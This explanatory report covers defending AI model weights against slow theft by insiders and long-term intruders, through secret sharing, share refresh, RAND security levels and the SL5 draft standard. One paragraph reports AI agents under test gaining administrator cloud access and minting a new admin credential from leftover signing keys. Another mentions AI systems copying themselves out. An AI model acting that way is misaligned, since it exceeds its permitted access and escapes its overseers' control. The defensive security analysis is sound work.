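# Protecting AI model weights from slow theft by insiders and long-term intruders

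## Model weights, secret sharing and attackers who move between machines

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text or other data well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so a company that wants to keep control of a leading model has to stop other people from copying them. An attacker can steal the weights in a single break-in. An employee, or an intruder who stays inside the company's network for months, can also steal them slowly, gaining keys, permissions and control of machines one at a time until together these give access to the weights.

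Cryptographers studied a similar kind of attacker in the 1990s. Their answer, proactive secret sharing, splits a secret among several custodians (people, machines or organisations that each hold one piece) and replaces all the pieces at intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times cannot be combined to recover the secret. It is a form of threshold custody, in which a minimum number of custodians must act together to use or release a secret. No AI developer appears to have publicly described a full deployment of proactive secret sharing for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability. Evidence on whether it would work and what it would cost therefore has to come from security standards, cryptographic schemes, a network that already refreshes its key shares, and thefts and intrusions in other settings.

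### Why a copy is enough

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, studied the security of weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An engineer can memorise the architecture, and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

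Stealing a model also defeats most of the developer's safety measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that many safeguards are in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a stolen model with one whose weights the developer has published. In both cases, malicious users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. But a thief faces none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage a legitimate developer to be cautious.

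RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. RAND counted this size as an advantage for the defender, since unauthorised copying of so much data is easier to notice or block. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression makes such theft easier, so the size of the advantage is open to dispute.

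Developers also have to guard the weights in more than one place. The weights are stored as files, along with backups and earlier versions. They travel over networks when a company moves them to the data centres that serve customers. While the model is answering questions, they sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Commercial models have to be available online almost constantly, so a developer cannot just keep the weights offline. But few people need to read the whole file. RAND pointed out that most uses only require running the model, so an interface can let people use it while making the weights hard to copy.

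### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's statement a year and a half earlier that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND was referring to a model from the French company Mistral and to Meta's LLaMA, which Meta offered to researchers, officials and members of civil society who applied for it. In March 2023 a user of the forum 4chan posted LLaMA's weights for anyone to download (Tech Newsday, *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, 2023). Meta was already distributing those files to outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a company can defend weights it means to keep private.

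No confirmed theft appears to have become public since then, up to early December 2026, though several incidents from 2026 are easy to mistake for one. For example, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling its Claude models, which means training other models to imitate their outputs. Anthropic says the laboratories gathered those outputs through proxy networks and fake accounts. Distillation requires many conversations with Claude but no copy of its weights, so dividing the weights among custodians would not prevent it.

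In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to about 40 companies. According to Fortune (2026), the access ran through an outside vendor's environment, and the group involved had reportedly been using the model since its release. The group was using the model on servers it did not control, so the operator could cut off its access, but an operator cannot stop someone who has copied the weights from running them elsewhere.

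An incident at OpenAI more closely resembles slow theft. AI agents under test there gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud and reached credentials for several internal systems, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate run the same day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. Whatever the motive, they obtained the kind of access and credentials a patient thief would seek first.

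The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle from a combinatorics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for every possible group of five, because each group must face at least one lock it cannot open, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses a short piece of algebra instead of locks.

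The simplest version requires two custodians to cooperate. Whoever splits the secret draws a straight line on a graph, with a random slope, so that it crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret. Each custodian gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can redraw it and read off the secret. One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

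Shamir made "no help" exact by replacing ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number. Suppose the prime is 11, the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3. The shares are the values of 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, or 10, 2 and 5 as remainders. The first two custodians subtract their shares to get 2 − 10 = −8, which leaves remainder 3, the slope. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the secret, 7. Someone with only the first share knows that a secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen uniformly at random, every secret remains as likely as it was before. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret.

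For a higher threshold a curve takes the place of the line. In *t*-of-*n* sharing, where any *t* of *n* custodians can rebuild the secret, the person who splits it picks a random polynomial

*q*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

whose constant term *a*₀ is the secret, and gives custodian number *i* the value *q*(*i*). The prime must exceed both the secret and *n*. Any *t* points fix the polynomial. With *t* − 1 points, each candidate secret still fits exactly one polynomial, and all the candidates remain equally likely.

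Shamir was as concerned with losing a secret as with leaking it. A single copy of a key in a safe is well hidden, but a fire could destroy it. Extra copies protect against fire but give thieves more places to look. Splitting the key into *n* = 2*t* − 1 shares, any *t* of which can recover it, improves on both approaches. With 3-of-5 sharing, the owner can lose any two shares and still recover the key, while a thief who has any two learns nothing about it.

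### Attackers who stay put and attackers who move

That guarantee depends on how many shares an attacker has stolen in total, no matter when. This is harmless against a static attacker, who controls the same custodians for as long as the system runs. If the attacker controls two custodians out of five, a threshold of three will still be safe in twenty years.

Suppose instead that the attacker breaks into one custodian each year. Each time, the defenders find the intrusion, restore the machine from a clean copy and keep using the same shares. The attacker never controls more than one machine at a time, but keeps each stolen share and by the third year has enough to reconstruct the secret.

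| Year | Custodian entered | Shares the attacker can combine if nothing changes | Shares the attacker can combine if all five change every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 3, enough to rebuild the secret | 1 |

Raising the threshold only delays the attacker. Five-of-five sharing would hold until the fifth year, but accidentally losing any one share would destroy the secret permanently. Changing the shares works better, for a reason Shamir had already recognized. A new random polynomial with the same constant term yields new shares of the same secret, and an attacker cannot combine shares from different polynomials to recover it.

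Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, formally modeled an intruder who moves between machines, which cryptographers now call the mobile adversary. Earlier work on secure computation among many machines limited the fraction of machines an attacker could corrupt over the system's whole life. Ostrovsky and Yung limited only the fraction corrupted at any one time, so the attacker could eventually take over every machine. At the start of each round, the attacker chooses a few machines to control fully and learns everything in their memory. When the attacker leaves a machine, that machine restarts with clean software and fresh randomness.

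Ostrovsky and Yung proved that, if the attacker controls a small enough fraction of the machines at any one time, the machines can keep a secret indefinitely by continually re-randomising their shares, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The proof relies on demanding conditions. Honest machines must really erase their old shares, and Ostrovsky and Yung state that protection is impossible without erasure. In a company, this would have to include shares in forgotten backups. The machines must also keep exchanging messages, since even a short pause lets the attacker catch up. Restarting a machine must restore software that the attacker could not have altered, and machines must recover as fast as the attacker infects them.

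The last condition fits the theft of weights least well. Ostrovsky and Yung were thinking of computer viruses, which they reasoned usually become noticeable after being active on a machine for long enough, whereas a spy tries hard to stay unnoticed. Their model does allow for an intruder who is never detected, provided the total number of corrupted machines stays under the limit, but that intruder permanently counts toward the limit. In 3-of-5 sharing, if two corrupt custodians are never detected, corrupting a third exposes the secret, however often the shares change.

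### The weights or the key

Secret sharing works on any data that can be written as numbers, so a developer could split the weights themselves, or encrypt the weights and split only the key. Shamir had the second option in mind. Encryption protects data, but the key then needs protection too, and Shamir wrote that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it".

Sharing model weights takes far more storage than sharing an encryption key, because each of Shamir's shares is about as large as the secret. An encryption key is commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so five shares of it take up roughly 160 bytes. Five shares of a two-terabyte model take up ten terabytes, and every refresh has to replace all of them.

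Sharing a key adds little overhead, but it protects only the encrypted copies of the weights. The chips that run the model need the weights in usable form, so some machine has to obtain the key and decrypt them. An attacker who controls that machine may be able to take the weights without targeting any of the key's custodians. Someone who has already copied the encrypted weights can also wait years for the key, and refreshing its shares does not change it. Encrypting the weights again under a new key does not protect the stolen copy, which the old key still opens.

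Splitting the weights means that no single stored file contains them all, but running the model normally reassembles them. In Shamir's example, each executive of a company carries a card with one share of the key that signs its cheques. Any three cards let a signing machine build a temporary copy of the key, sign and destroy the copy. Shamir concluded that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secret, but this holds only between signatures, since the machine contains the whole key while it signs. Signing a cheque takes only a moment, whereas a popular model answers questions day and night, so the full copy of its weights is always present unless the machines can compute on separate shares or the hardware can hide the weights from whoever operates it.

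How well any such arrangement would protect a model's weights therefore depends on three things. The first is whether the custodians hold shares of the weights, of a key that encrypts them, or only of the right to approve an action. The second is how quickly an attacker compromises custodians, compared with how often the shares change and how quickly the defenders evict an intruder. The third is where the secret is reconstructed, how long it stays whole, and who controls it during that time.

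## RAND's five security levels and the SL5 standard

How fast an attacker can take over custodians depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level for each. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, while a system at SL5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, has since started writing a standard for SL5. RAND and the Task Force both want several people to approve the most sensitive actions, but neither asks developers to split a secret into shares and refresh them.

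### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two experts on insider threats. It used the interviews and published material to compile 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. A method made the list if RAND found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

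The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. The experts assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The published scores are a rough centre of the experts' opinions, since some gave only ranges or comments. The experts mostly agreed about less capable attackers and disagreed much more about state attackers.

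| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
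| Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets understate what states can do because they leave out tools and access that a state already has. RAND notes that a state can reuse a capability across many operations, so each new attack costs it far less than the first.

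RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. It groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Many of the defences also overlap, since an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop or account looks much like an insider.

States can recruit insiders too. The experts scored bribery 1 for lone attackers, 4 for syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Training someone to get a job at the company scored 1 for syndicates, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the matching attack scored above 1, then adjusted the level with its experts. By that rule, defences against bribery start at SL3 and defences against planted candidates start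 at SL4.

These estimates suggest that a threshold that defeats a criminal group may do little against a state that can corrupt most of the people it approaches. Suppose an attacker approaches all five custodians of a 3-of-5 scheme, and each approach has an independent 20 percent chance of success. The attacker then wins over at least three custodians about 6 percent of the time. If the chance is 80 percent, this rises to about 94 percent. The calculation only illustrates the difference, because RAND's scores apply to a whole company with weak defences, not to a carefully chosen custodian. The approaches would not be independent either, because one custodian who reports a bribe could warn the rest.

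### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. At SL2, a developer encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys in a key management system, but researchers can still leave untracked copies around the internal network. SL3 eliminates untracked copies, and SL4 and SL5 restrict the machines that hold the remaining ones.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
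| Storage | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less-secure uses | Physically separate setups with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights |
| Copies | Approval from several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy | SL3 rules, with every copy inside a protected setup | No full copy outside the isolated network except in the special hardware |
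| Access | No direct reading of the weights outside an isolated network, and two approvals for changes to sensitive code | Guards and digital systems that stop even two people from entering without further approval | No work on the system alone, and no way to recover a lost key |
| Use | Restricted interfaces, limited output or an isolated room | Confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's operator | Special hardware that allows only running and fine-tuning the model |

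At SL3, RAND offers three ways to let people work with weights they cannot copy. The first is an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. The second is a server where researchers run their own code but which releases very little data. The third gives engineers free use of the weights in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage. RAND would allow 100 people to use the server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

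The custodians here can only give approval. Requiring several approvals protects against one dishonest employee, but an attacker who controls several employees' devices could use one to propose a change to the software guarding the weights and the others to approve it. To counter this, RAND asks at SL4 for a delay, such as 24 hours, between proposal and approval, so that other people have time to see a malicious change and block it. The delay works only if someone outside the attacker's control notices the change.

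For SL5, RAND recommends developing a new kind of hardware security module for AI. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that can use a cryptographic key without revealing it, and RAND took the idea from how the internet's root certificate authorities protect their keys. The new device would hold the model's weights as well as the key. It would run or fine-tune the model but have no command for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left many questions open, including how the devices would exchange data quickly enough to train a model.

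At SL5, RAND also rules out any system for recovering lost keys, because such a system gives attackers another way in. RAND does not discuss whether this ban covers the spare shares in a secret-sharing scheme like Shamir's, which guard against accidental loss.

### The Task Force's draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. A web copy attributed to the SL5 Task Force (2026) lists a June 4 update but keeps the same version number, and no later version appears to have come out. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

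Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They argue that such a model would be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. This assumption makes strict isolation more practical, because the network they describe is poorly suited to running a public chatbot. It has no connection to outside networks and no part that the public can reach.

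Inside this network, the weights are kept on isolated groups of machines that the draft calls weight enclaves. All work that requires direct access to the weights happens there, including training the model, running it and studying its internals. The enclaves run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and try out code in them interactively. Experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the network.

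Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between enclaves, so large amounts of data must be moved on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. They mention carrying training updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative.

Unlike secret sharing, this design keeps the whole model in one heavily guarded enclave and restricts what can leave. Each additional enclave with its own copy of the weights gives an attacker another complete target, whereas more custodians in a sharing scheme can raise the number the attacker has to corrupt.

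The draft divides authority over the weights between people. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations, and if an operation involves the weights, at least one of them must belong to SenL-5, the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. In threshold-custody terms, the threshold is two, so two corrupt custodians could satisfy the approval rule, although they would still face the other controls.

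Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far a private company can investigate its staff, and they leave open whether adequate vetting would require government help. They also count AI systems that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, but defer measures specific to these systems to later drafts.

Traffic between facilities on the wider network has to pass through at least two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different supplier. The second device encrypts the already encrypted data, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's product still has to break the other. This rule comes from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". It protects data only in transit, so it doesn't stop an intruder already inside one of the facilities. The draft lists as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a determined state.

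The draft also requires AI chips that can hide the weights from the host computer. Commercial chips only partly supported this when the draft came out.

### Split knowledge without share refresh

Under the draft, developers can enforce the two-person rule in either of two ways. One is an approval workflow, in which software carries out an action after two people have agreed to it. The other is what Thiergart and colleagues call "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms". In key management, split knowledge means dividing a key so that no single person knows all of it. Shamir's method with a threshold of two would qualify, and so would splitting a key into two parts that are both required.

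An approval workflow can leave the whole key on a machine that releases it when the approvals arrive. Someone who controls that machine may be able to skip the approvals. If two people hold separate parts of the key, the machine has no complete key to release until both act. A developer could comply with the draft by using the workflow, without splitting any secret.

Neither RAND's benchmarks nor the draft standard uses the terms "secret sharing" or "share refresh", and neither gives an interval for replacing the parts of a split key. They do contain related measures. RAND suggests changing passwords every several months at SL2. At SL3, it calls for permissions to expire unless somebody renews them, and for developers to frequently compare their security software with a protected reference copy to find tampering, though it does not say how often. Ostrovsky and Yung relied on a stronger step,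 restarting a machine with clean software each time the attacker left it.

In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues would repeat background checks every 13 months for SenL-5 staff and every 18 months for staff in the least sensitive roles. They also reproduce NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who give dual authorization, which makes it harder for any two to collude. Rotation is not enough to protect a split key, because a former custodian who kept a copy of one part could still combine it with the other part years later. The developer would also have to replace both parts and disable the old ones.

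### Limiting how much data can leave

RAND and the Task Force both want a physical limit on outgoing data in case the other defences fail. A developer could, for example, connect the protected machines to the outside through a low-capacity cable. Even an intruder who controlled every machine behind the cable could not send data out faster than the cable can carry it.

The time needed to steal a model this way is its size divided by the permitted rate. For SL4, RAND suggests that all connections leaving a protected setup should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, an attacker could take about 100 gigabytes a year from a two-terabyte model and would need about 20 years to copy all of it.

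A thief may not need a complete copy. RAND points out that models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, a 4-bit version is a quarter of the size, and a thief could extract it in five years. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a fraction of those parts might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller. Research on compression weakens these limits further by reducing the amount of data a thief has to extract.

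RAND suggests different limits at different levels. For a two-terabyte model, they work out as follows.

| Suggested limit | Data allowed out per year | Time for a full copy | Time for a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 percent of model size per year, on a server that runs researchers' code | 20 GB | 100 years | 25 years |
| SL4: 5 percent per year, across all connections from a protected setup | 100 GB | 20 years | 5 years |
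| SL5: 50 GB per month, from a completely isolated network | 600 GB | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |

The SL5 figure is the loosest of the three for a model of this size, but it comes with other restrictions. Several people must review and approve each release of data from the isolated network, and RAND expects such releases to be rare. The storage devices used for them can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The SL5 figure is also a fixed number of gigabytes, so it becomes a smaller share of the weights as models grow.

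A cap slows a patient thief but doesn't make them start over, because data taken in January and December comes from the same file and can be combined. Secret sharing has the same weakness unless the shares are refreshed. An attacker who controls more accounts or machines can also steal the model faster. In another SL3 example, RAND gives each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One account would need almost 42 years to remove the 500-gigabyte 4-bit copy, while all 50 together would need ten months. Similarly, if the SL4 limit applied separately to each protected setup, an intruder in 20 setups could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year.

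Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the rate, which they say should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They say the approach requires the model to be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, a limit low enough to protect the weights would also block legitimate work, and the developer would need other controls.

The condition is hard to meet for a model that serves customers. At roughly four bytes of text per token, a model that continuously produces 100 tokens a second sends out about 12.6 gigabytes a year. Eight such streams would use up the 100 gigabytes in the SL4 example in a year. A company doing research inside the enclave can manage with less output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, combining results, and moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave.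 RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits were worthwhile, with some considering them very useful and barely disruptive and others considering them ineffective and seriously disruptive.

### Whether developers will reach SL5

Company commitments have been well below SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, reviewed policies that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published in 2025. Nevo found that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the plan was not meant to stop an employee from slowly stealing such a model. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

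The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic are listed as contributors to the draft SL5 standard. Their involvement does not commit either company to the standard, and according to the draft, contributors may not endorse everything in it. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. On the present path, the group expects AI to begin automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

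RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible, and some of its experts believed that no system could ever do much to hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. RAND describes the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that one could "plausibly" claim as much for SL5.

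Even if SL5 is technically possible, companies may refuse to adopt it. Isolation slows daily work, and strict supplier rules would exclude much of the software and hardware that developers now use. A company that finds the full requirements too expensive could adopt a weaker version and call it equivalent. Nevo also argues that if only one company invested heavily in security, it would fall behind its rivals, while other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

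The SL5 Task Force responds that developers do not have to accept all these burdens now. It wants companies to have the option of switching to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said the aim was to have that option ready within three years. The target in the draft standard is now 2028 or 2029. Nevo similarly argues that developing the tools in advance does not itself slow AI progress, and that governments and companies can decide later when to use them.

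This reasonably answers the worry about adoption, since a company may accept restrictions in an emergency that it would reject today. It does not settle whether SL5 would stop a leading state. The option is also expensive to create. Thiergart and colleagues stress that developers cannot add shielded buildings or new chip features at short notice, and Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Somebody would have to spend most of that money years before knowing whether any company would switch.

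## The 1995 proactive secret sharing scheme

Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force requires share refresh, but a detailed procedure for it has been public since 1995, when Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues published *Proactive Secret Sharing*. The paper turned Ostrovsky and Yung's work on the mobile adversary into a scheme that ordinary servers could run. Ostrovsky and Yung had relied on general methods for computing jointly on secret data, which Schultz, in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (2007), considered too inefficient for practical use. The 1995 scheme needs only Shamir's polynomials, a way of checking shares, public-key encryption and digital signatures.

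Herzberg and colleagues wanted to protect secrets that the owner cannot simply replace, such as a master signing key, medical records or Coca-Cola's formula. Model weights are similar, since replacing them means training another model, and the old one stays useful to a thief. Under the scheme, the custodians replace all their shares at the start of each period, which might last a day or a week.

### Refreshing shares by adding zero

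A dealer first splits the secret using Shamir's method and privately sends each custodian a share. Herzberg and colleagues assume this setup is secure. The dealer knows the whole secret, so a thief who finds the dealer's copy needs no shares.

The refresh works because polynomials add point by point. Adding a random polynomial whose constant term is zero changes the shares but leaves the secret as it was. Handing out the values of such a polynomial is called zero-sharing. At the start of each period, every custodian does three things:

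1. It picks a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1 with a constant term of zero.
2. It privately sends each of the other custodians the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number, and keeps the value at its own number.
3. It adds the values it now holds, one from each custodian, to its old share. It then erases everything except the new share.

This example uses arithmetic modulo 11, as before, but with 2-of-3 sharing. The secret is 7, and the line 7 + 3*x* gives the three custodians shares of 10, 2 and 5. To refresh the shares, they choose lines through zero with slopes of 1, 2 and 2.

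| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Value from custodian 1 (slope 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Value from custodian 2 (slope 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value from custodian 3 (slope 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| New share (remainder after division by 11) | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 8*x*, which no custodian has had to write down. Custodians 1 and 2 can still rebuild the secret. Subtracting custodian 1's share from custodian 2's gives 1 − 4 = −3, which leaves remainder 8 when divided by 11, so the new slope is 8. Subtracting the slope from custodian 1's share gives 4 − 8 = −4, which leaves remainder 7, the secret.

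A thief who combines custodian 1's old share, 10, with custodian 2's new share, 1, gets a slope of 2 and a secret of 8, which is wrong. All eleven possible secrets remain equally likely, as they do when the thief has only one share.

Every custodian contributes a zero-sharing so that no single custodian controls how the shares change. In 3-of-5 sharing, if one custodian made the only zero-sharing, an attacker who controlled it would know how every share had changed and could update shares stolen earlier. When all five contribute, an attacker who controls one custodian learns too little about the total change to do this.

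### Catching custodians who cheat

These steps are enough if intruders only read data. An intruder who also interferes could destroy the secret, for example by using a polynomial whose constant term is not zero, or by sending values that do not all lie on the same polynomial. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing, which lets recipients check their shares without seeing anyone else's. The scheme mainly uses a method by the cryptographer Paul Feldman.

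Each custodian publishes a disguised version of every coefficient in its polynomial. To disguise a number *a*, it raises a fixed number *g* to the power *a* and takes the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. If the numbers are well chosen and of the size used in practice, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover *a* from the result. Anyone can still check sums, because multiplying powers of *g* adds their exponents.

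For the small example, *p* = 23 and *g* = 2 will do, because the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps when divided by 23. Custodian 2 chose a slope of 2 and publishes 2² = 4. Custodian 3 receives the value 6 and computes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves remainder 18. The published number should give the same result when raised to the power 3, custodian 3's number, and 4³ is also 64. If custodian 2 had sent 7 instead, custodian 3 would have found 2⁷ = 128, with remainder 13, and noticed the mismatch. In general, the recipient with number *j* checks that

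*g*ᵘ = *C*₁ʲ × *C*₂^(*j*²) × … × *C*ₜ₋₁^(*j*^(*t*−1)) (mod *p*),

where *u* is the value received and the *C*s are the published numbers. The product has no factor for a constant term, so a polynomial that would change the secret fails the check.

A custodian that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation. The accused custodian must reveal the disputed value and show that it matches the encrypted message it sent earlier. Everyone can check this, so the honest custodians agree on which of the two is cheating. They leave the cheating custodian's polynomial out of the refresh and alert the system's managers, who can restart its machine.

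Feldman's method leaks a little information because it publishes a disguised version of the secret, which can reveal, for example, whether the secret is odd or even. Herzberg and colleagues suggest hiding the real secret inside a longer number, or using a related method by Torben Pedersen whose published values reveal nothing about the secret. This choice matters more for secrets that must be protected for decades, because a large quantum computer could undo Feldman's disguise.

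### Restoring lost shares and stolen keys

An attacker who cannot read enough shares may try to destroy shares instead. In 3-of-5 sharing, losing three shares destroys the secret, and an attacker could do this by damaging one each year. The custodians therefore keep disguised versions of everyone's current share and compare them at every refresh. If one custodian's value differs from the majority's record, the others help it recover the correct share.

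The other custodians hide their shares before sending them, because the recovering custodian could use the unhidden shares to rebuild the secret. They do this by adding random polynomials that equal zero only at the recovering custodian's number. Suppose custodian 3 loses its share, 9, while custodians 1 and 2 hold 4 and 1. Custodians 1 and 2 jointly choose a random line that passes through zero at *x* = 3, say 5(*x* − 3), which has remainders of 1 and 6 at their own positions. They add these to their shares and send custodian 3 the sums, 5 and 7. The line through those points reaches 9 at *x* = 3, which is the lost share. At *x* = 0 it reaches 3, from which custodian 3 learns nothing about the secret.

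Custodians also have private keys for signing and decrypting messages. An attacker who copies those keys could read later refresh messages or impersonate the custodian, even after being evicted. Each custodian therefore picks new keys every period and signs the new public key with the old private key. An attacker who still has the old key can announce a false replacement, but the custodian will also announce the real one. Two valid announcements prove that someone has stolen the key, so the managers restart the machine.

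The order matters. Custodians renew their own keys, then find and restore damaged shares, and only then refresh all the shares.

### What has to be true

Herzberg and colleagues proved that the secret stays both hidden and recoverable if their assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Attackers corrupt fewer than *t* custodians in each period | They rebuild the secret |
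| Honest custodians form a majority | Corrupt custodians can block recovery or damage the secret |
| Defenders can evict intruders and restart misbehaving machines at once | An intruder receives every new share |
| Honest custodians erase old shares and refresh data | A thief combines leftovers from the same period |
| Custodians can exchange private, authenticated messages, and broadcasts reach everyone | Eavesdroppers learn how shares changed, or custodians disagree about who cheated |
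| All custodians share a clock | Some refresh late or not at all |
| Attackers cannot break the encryption, signatures or share checks | They read or forge refresh messages |
| Setup is sound, and managers reinstall the right software and public keys | An attacker controls a machine that everyone trusts |

An honest majority is necessary only against attackers who interfere. With 4-of-5 sharing, an intruder who only reads three shares learns nothing about the secret, but if the intruder also destroys them, the two honest custodians cannot rebuild it. For a *t*-of-*n* scheme to survive *t* − 1 corrupt custodians who may destroy their shares, *n* must be at least 2*t* − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 sharing. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) later presented a form of proactive secret sharing for cases where most custodians may be corrupt.

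Evicting a quiet intruder is harder to guarantee. The checks catch custodians who send wrong values or fail to take part, but an intruder who only copies data can let the machine follow every step correctly, leaving nobody with grounds for an accusation. The defenders would have to restart machines on a schedule or detect the intruder some other way, which can take months, as it did in the BRICKSTORM intrusions.

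### Break-ins during a refresh

During a refresh, a custodian briefly holds both its old share and its new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a custodian corrupted during the refresh as corrupt in both the old and new periods.

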